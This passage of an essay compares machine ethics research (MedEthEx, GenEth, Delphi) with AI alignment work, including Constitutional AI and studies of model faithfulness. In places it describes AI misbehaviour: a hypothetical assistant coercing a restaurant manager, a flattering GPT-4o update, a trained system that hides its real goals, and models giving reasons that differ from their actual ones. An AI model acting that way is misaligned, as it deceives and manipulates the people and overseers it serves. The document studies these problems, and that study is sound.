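Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected learning ethical principles from cases, because the machine might learn a coincidence in its examples. They retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognise shadows. GenEth's driving principle has a similar flaw, a clause that favours staying in lane whatever the danger. Unlike the army, the Andersons could find the flaw by reading the clause.

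Muehlhauser and Helm were less hostile to machine ethics than Yampolskiy. They quoted with approval the Andersons' point that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". They admitted that they couldn't show every moral theory would fail, and they listed Ross's prima facie duties, citing the Andersons' work, among the theories they had not examined. They wanted a machine ethics fit for superintelligence and suggested a family of theories that includes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but they left open how to compute what people would value on reflection.

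### How far the Andersons' replies go

In 2021, Gounaris and Kosteletos cited Yampolskiy's 2011 paper when they asked the Andersons whether one ethical theory could cover every situation a machine might meet. Susan Anderson replied that for the foreseeable future autonomous machines would work in particular domains, each with a limited number of ethically relevant features. Michael Anderson said that he and Susan had deliberately kept to immediate, practical concerns because they hoped to win over sceptical scientists. Consistent with this, Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, pointed to a South Korean plan to put a robot in every home by 2010.

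This is a good defence of machine ethics for care robots, because a robot that reminds people to take their pills doesn't need ethical principles that cover every situation. But it is also a concession to Yampolskiy and Fox on superhuman systems. A principle learned for one domain isn't guaranteed to work outside it, and general-purpose systems have no fixed domain.

Susan Anderson added a second limit in her 2016 Project Syndicate essay, *The promise of ethical machines*. She argued that people should let machines act autonomously only where ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour. This would rule out the Golem Genie, since ethicists don't agree on how to run the universe. But the rule works only if the people who deploy machines follow it, and they can make exceptions. In 2021 she told Gounaris and Kosteletos that she and Michael had until recently opposed autonomous machines in life-and-death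 situations, but that she now made an exception for driverless cars because they would kill fewer people than human drivers do. She thought this was consistent with her earlier view, since humans would still set the rules the cars follow.

The Andersons are in a better position on proof than Yampolskiy's challenge suggests, because MedEthEx's rule covers so few possible cases that anyone can check them all by hand. Michael Anderson also wanted guarantees, and said in the 2021 interview that deep learning systems were unlikely to be acceptable unless someone could guarantee their ethical behaviour, which he found hard to imagine. But the Andersons have no argument that a principle would survive if the machine rewrote itself. Yampolskiy's 2011 proposal didn't supply one either, since he set that problem as a challenge for others.

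Muehlhauser and Helm invited readers to test the theories they had skipped against the genie, and MedEthEx is simple enough to test this way. Ross's duties do well at first, because the disasters listed above come from pursuing a single aim to the limit, and killing everyone to end suffering would violate several of the duties at once. But MedEthEx scores a second attempt at persuasion as only a small loss of autonomy, because a health care worker can do no more than talk. If a machine that could talk anyone into anything followed the same rule, it would overcome every refusal that was less than fully autonomous and risked any harm, and still score the loss of autonomy as small. An ethicist could correct the score, but would first have to think of the problem.

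The objection about motivation is the hardest for the Andersons to answer. Their best reply is the design of their programs. Susan Anderson told Gounaris and Kosteletos that all of a machine's actions, however trivial, should fall under its learned principle. If a program simply takes the action that the principle ranks highest, it has no other motive to compete with the principle. This reply works for a small program whose code people can read, but not for a system that acquires its goals through training, which could give all the right answers about ethics while pursuing something else.

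The Andersons came close to discussing this in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which each contributor replied separately. They said that ethical machines would lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and they welcomed this because they didn't want machines to be able to act unethically. Yampolskiy and Fox didn't want machines to be full moral agents either. But the Andersons seem to assume that a machine without full moral agency can't go wrong on its own. Muehlhauser and Helm had denied this, arguing that a machine that maximises paperclips needs no sentience or understanding to be dangerous, only great skill at reaching its goal.

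The same disagreement underlies the boldest claim in Susan Anderson's 2016 essay, "Ethical machines would pose no threat to humanity." If an ethical machine is one that reliably does what is right, this is nearly true by definition, and the hard part is knowing whether a particular machine is ethical in that sense. In 2021 she attributed the danger to machines modelled on humans, with faults such as self-centredness and favouring one's own group, and to the people who would use them. Safety researchers worried more about a machine with no human faults but a badly specified goal.

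Michael Anderson's views were closer to theirs. He told Gounaris and Kosteletos that superintelligence might never become a reality, but that if it did, people who had given little thought to how it should treat them would probably have little say in how it did. He also hoped that AI might preserve intelligence if humanity died out, since intelligence currently exists only in fragile human bodies.

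### Criticism from ethicists

Safety researchers thought machine ethics did too little about powerful machines. Some ethicists doubted that anyone should give machines moral decisions in the first place. In 2018, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticised six reasons for building artificial moral agents, machines that can make moral decisions. Poulsen and colleagues list them:

- such machines are inevitable;
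- they will prevent harm;
- the public needs to be able to trust machines;
- they will prevent immoral use;
- they will reason about morality better than people do;
- building them will improve our understanding of morality.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a system that estimates whether an emergency caller is having a heart attack but leaves the decision to a human. The Andersons accepted the distinction and replied that they, too, wanted humans involved where the ethics was in dispute. They considered it inevitable that there would be autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and therefore that machine ethics would be needed. This answers the charge that they wanted to hand over every moral role to machines, but it doesn't show that such machines need to reason about ethics. Careful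 design and ordinary safety rules might be enough for many of them.

The 2019 reply had eight co-authors, who did not jointly defend all six reasons and agreed only that the research was worth doing. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, valued the research as science but doubted that it was wise to use artificial moral agents in the real world. Adam Poulsen wanted them in care work but not in surgery, where an ethical decision partway through an operation might injure the patient.

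Two other critiques are closer to the safety researchers' worries. Miles Brundage argued in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) that machine ethics can make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, and that even a complete technical solution wouldn't ensure good results for society. Stephen Cave and colleagues, in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), warned that ethical machines might fail, come under the control of bad actors, displace other value systems, come to deserve moral concern, and weaken people's own moral agency. The Andersons' preference for clear cases reduces the danger of imposing disputed values, but it doesn't prevent someone from altering a machine's principle after the machine is released.

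### Relations since 2011

The two communities were never completely separate. The Andersons' 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, included a chapter by J. Storrs Hall on self-improving machines, so Yampolskiy and Fox overstated how far the field had ignored such machines. Moor, who had contributed to the 2005 symposium, co-edited the 2012 volume in which Muehlhauser and Helm published their chapter. When they concluded that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, they cited, among other works, the symposium's paper on deontic logic.

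Later, philosophers working on alignment took up some of the same questions. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, published *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* in *Minds and Machines*. In a passage that Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), he wrote that the task was to choose principles suited to a world where reasonable people disagree, rather than to find the true moral theory and put it into machines. Gabriel thought any aligned system has to cope with such disagreement, which the Andersons had treated as a reason to keep machines out of a decision.

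In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) brought machine ethics and AI safety closer together. They discussed biased algorithms and long-term safety as parts of one problem, and asked whether AI systems could be compassionate or count as moral agents, questions machine ethicists had long debated. They also noted that most technical work on alignment dealt with one person and one machine, and called for more attention to society as a whole.

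By 2025, Vishwanath and Slavkovik found researchers using "machine ethics" and "AI alignment" interchangeably. In their account the fields still differ, because machine ethics draws on moral philosophy and tries to build ethical theories into machines, while alignment draws more on political theory and human consensus. They judged that neither field was closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour, because existing machines implement ethical theories only partly, and consensus depends on whom developers ask and changes over time.

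In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) treats safety and ethics as two possible aims of alignment, alongside others such as legality and the user's intentions. He also distinguishes types of alignment by whose standards apply, an individual's or a group's, and by whether those standards cover only the result or also how the machine achieves it. For example, an assistant that threatens a restaurant manager to get the right booking may meet a standard for the result but not one for how it was achieved.

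Baum also imagined that philosophers had discovered the correct moral theory and engineers had built it into every robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, and it never comes back because, under the theory, helping the world's poorest matters more. As Susan Anderson promised, the robot is no threat to humanity, but it is useless to the family. Her proposal partly avoids this problem, since a robot built for one household would learn duties for that setting.

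In this scheme, machine ethics is meant to make machines act for the right reasons, which addresses the question of motivation that Yampolskiy and Fox raised in 2012. Baum cites the Andersons' 2011 collection as an example of making ethical considerations an explicit part of how a machine decides. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning need something similar wherever they must behave ethically in new situations, because behaviour learned from rewards alone is fragile. His argument is conceptual and does not yet answer the old objection that a trained system could represent the right reasons but act on others.

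## Whose judgments to learn from, and whether principles should be explicit

The Andersons and later alignment researchers all taught machines from human judgments, but the Andersons wanted those judgments to come from ethicists, while developers of language models have mostly relied on paid raters and users. The two groups also disagreed about whether a machine has to end up with principles that people can read.

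### Ethicists or the public

Susan Anderson chose to use ethicists' judgments because she thought ordinary people too often behave badly. In 2021 Gounaris and Kosteletos asked her about the value-loading problem, which is how to get a machine to understand and adopt human values. She answered that designers shouldn't build in all human values, since people are prone to unethical behaviour and we can do better. They also asked whether imposing our values on a machine would violate its autonomy, which she thought wasn't a worry until machines have the qualities of full ethical agents. Michael Anderson added that ethics has experts like any other academic discipline, and that people overlook this because they make ethical decisions every day.

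Not everyone accepts that there are moral experts of the kind this requires. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it, and argues that both assumptions still need examining. The Andersons' method assumes less, because it uses only cases on which ethicists agree. But most other people probably agree about many of those cases too, so it isn't obvious how much the ethicists add.

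Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, made the opposite proposal at the first machine ethics symposium. Most people behave ethically without studying ethics, they argued, just as they speak without studying grammar. They asked whether it might be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few". Their program searched Japanese web pages for emotional words near the name of a thing or an action, and gave the stronger words extra weight:

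positiveness = (liked + 1.3 × loved) / (disliked + 1.3 × hated)

The printed formula has the fraction upside down, apparently by mistake. Beer scores well, especially cold beer, but warm beer scores badly. A household robot would combine such scores with a measure of how usual an action is and do what most people in its culture would do. Rzepka and Araki also found about 41 times as much on the web about what to do after cutting a finger as about what to do when ruling the world. They suggested that a robot could use such counts to ignore peculiar options.

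They admitted that majorities can be wrong, but expected the errors to be harmless, like not knowing the latest measurement of Mount Everest. This defence is weak because a widely shared prejudice does far more damage than an error about a mountain's height. The Andersons expected people to demand better-than-average conduct from a machine.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried something close to Rzepka and Araki's idea on a much larger scale. Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It takes a short description of an action and returns a verdict. The verdict is "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On examples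 held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task.

The researchers then tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers added the word "should" to each statement, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of Delphi's errors came from describing the world as it is. Delphi also judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

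These failures support Susan Anderson's worry about copying people, since few ethicists would deny that the poor have a right to own property. The repairs also support her a little. Jiang and colleagues first added new crowd judgments on about 78,000 questions from Delphi's public website, many of them about race and gender, which cut the error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version they added ten explicit moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged questions that had been hard for Delphi, and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues saw the crowd's judgments and the philosopher's rules as the two halves of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which the Andersons had also adapted.

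Commercial developers have used a third kind of teacher, hired contractors. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 of them to write and rank answers. They followed OpenAI's written instructions, so the model learned partly from the contractors and partly from the company. Learning directly from users has its own problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People don't always reward the answer that is best for them, which is a reason to doubt approval alone as a guide to ethics, whether it comes from millions of people or a few.

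### The public as a tie-breaker

Susan Anderson made one concession to the public. After discussions with Edmond Awad, a researcher at the University of Exeter, she accepted that people should have a say in what driverless cars do when someone may die. She believed the cars would save lives and wanted people to accept them, but thought that a death in Arizona had helped turn people against them. Letting people vote on the rules might change their minds, so her argument doesn't depend on the public being right. She expected ethicists and others to challenge the majority's rules over time, as happens with laws.

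Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, had already turned this into a procedure. The co-authors included both Andersons and Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University. Experts choose the features that might matter, and the public votes on dilemmas built from them. Inductive logic programming, the method behind GenEth, then produces a rule for the machine and a policy for people to read. The public's votes decide only when experts can't agree. One of the paper's examples is a German ethics commission on automated driving, which prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then immediately wrote that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

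They tried the procedure on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare. The roughly 15,500 answers came mostly from college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. The dilemmas all set people crossing the road legally against people crossing illegally, and varied their number, sex and age.

Awad and colleagues summed up the majority's policy as sparing the legal over the illegal. The majority did this in all 16 dilemmas, so a single condition on legality is enough to reproduce every vote. But the rule the program learned for the car also has conditions on how many women, men and children each action spares. These conditions weren't needed to reproduce the votes, and the German commission had strictly prohibited distinctions by age or gender.

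The policy meant for human readers has a different fault. For four of the dilemmas with children, the worked example uses verdicts that Awad and colleagues invented for an earlier demonstration instead of the public's. The resulting principle sets the lower bound for legality at -3, so low that the principle endorses both actions in the first dilemma. With the public's votes, the same procedure gives a bound of +3, which does mean sparing the people who obey the law. Stating the principles explicitly makes mistakes like these easy to find, but it did not prevent them.

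Awad and colleagues also considered inverse reinforcement learning but rejected it as circular, because they thought it would need a measure of how preferable each action is in order to learn one. This objection is wrong, because the method infers the reward, and a reward model can learn such a measure from the same kind of pairwise votes they collected.

### A language model against an ethicist

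In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* advice column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

This shows how people see the advice, and Susan Anderson could reply that members of the public lack the expertise to assess an ethicist's work. They may also have been judging the prose. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers tried to reduce the influence of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, and they chose participants with knowledge and experience of ethical decisions.

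Still, the result is awkward for the view that machines need ethicists to teach them case by case. GPT-4o learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing and from raters who were mostly not philosophers. Its training text probably included plenty of moral philosophy too, so it isn't purely a case of learning from either the millions or the few. Ordinary writing also brings biases. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, the technology for which Susan Anderson was willing to consult the public.

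### From principles to judgments and back

The Andersons wanted explicit principles so that a machine could justify its choices, and they compared this to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. They also argued that a machine can use a principle to decide what to do in situations its designers didn't foresee.

Jiang and colleagues nearly reverse this last argument. They say it is hard for machines to apply abstract rules to real situations because the rules conflict. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, for example, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people you love. Official principles often have the same weakness. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) count more than 80 documents giving guidance on AI ethics and find many of them vague or in conflict. For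 instance, making a system fully transparent also makes it easier to attack. The Andersons would agree that a list of values isn't enough, which is why GenEth learned how to settle conflicts between duties.

Developers of language models have nonetheless returned to written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments about harmful answers with a constitution, a written statement of principles for training and guiding a language model. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle picked at random, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the researchers use its choices to train a reward model. People still judged which answers were helpful.

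Constitutional AI goes from principles to judgments, whereas GenEth went from judgments to principles. A closer modern counterpart to GenEth is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Arduin Findeis and colleagues, which starts with pairs of answers that people have already compared and looks for principles that would explain their choices. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that might explain the choice.
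2. The program groups similar suggestions together.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often it predicts the person's choice, gets it wrong or doesn't apply.
5. The program keeps the principles that help most overall.

To test the short list of principles, the researchers give it to a language model and measure how well the model reproduces the original choices. In one test they reversed all the human preferences in a dataset, so that a model using its default standards would do badly. A capable model could follow the reversed preferences much better with the recovered principles than without them.

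The method differs most from GenEth in its fifth step. Suppose one principle predicts 30 choices correctly and 10 wrongly, while another predicts 12 correctly and none wrongly. Inverse Constitutional AI would rank the first higher because its net score is 20 against 12. GenEth would reject the first because no GenEth clause may cover a negative case. Tolerating errors makes sense with thousands of raters who disagree, while GenEth's strictness makes sense with a few carefully considered verdicts from ethicists. With either method, several different sets of principles can fit the same choices, so a good fit doesn't prove that people chose for those reasons.

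### Teaching models the reasons

A constitution doesn't make a language model an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. It shapes the model during training, and the model's behaviour afterwards depends on what it learned, whereas GenEth's principle directly determines which action ranks highest.

Recent evidence suggests that teaching reasons helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution helped too, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

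These experiments are some of the best support for the Andersons' argument about new situations, because the lessons that involved reasons carried over further than the narrow practice did. They also bear on the Andersons' decision to begin with an adviser in an unexpected way, because learning to advise others changed how the model itself behaved.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. The five values somewhat resemble Ross's duties, but unlike Ross, OpenAI makes faithfulness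 the foundation and sets firm boundaries around the whole list.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, cautioned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* may therefore be an exception, or may depend on the tests used.

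People also can't rely on a model's explanations to find out which principles it uses. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for their choice. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They put hints in the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

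Newer models may state their reasons more accurately, but these experiments show that a plausible reason isn't necessarily the real one, which is measured evidence for the motivation objection. The version of Delphi with Gert's rules partly answers the objection, because it displays the smaller judgments behind each verdict and how they conflict. But many of those judgments still come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

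### Scarce data and the demand for a guarantee

At the end of the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said that deep learning didn't seem to have much to offer machine ethics, because it needs a lot of data and there is little data about ethics. He was wrong, and some of the evidence already existed. Social Chemistry, the largest source of Delphi's training data, came out in 2020.

More importantly, language models need few ethical examples once they have learned from general text. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments. That is far more than the six driving cases GenEth used, but a small team could collect that many, so a shortage of examples is no longer a good reason to prefer a logical learner like GenEth.

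He doubted that people would accept deep learning systems without a guarantee, but millions of people take advice from chatbots that come with none. The demand for a guarantee is more defensible as a standard for what people ought to accept. Delphi disagreed with its own crowdworkers about 7% of the time, and testing cannot rule out bad behaviour in situations the tests leave out.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that ethics benchmarks have a more basic problem than incompleteness. Researchers need an answer key to score a machine's ethics, and by using one they assume that moral questions have objectively correct answers and that the key contains them. LaCroix and Luccioni think this assumption is rarely justified. They would rather talk about values than ethics, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

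Their argument counts against the Andersons too, because the Ethical Turing Test relied on an answer key, written by ethicists. People can check every possible case for MedEthEx, but not for a language model. Even a complete check guarantees only that the program follows its rule, so people still have to decide whether the ethicists were right.
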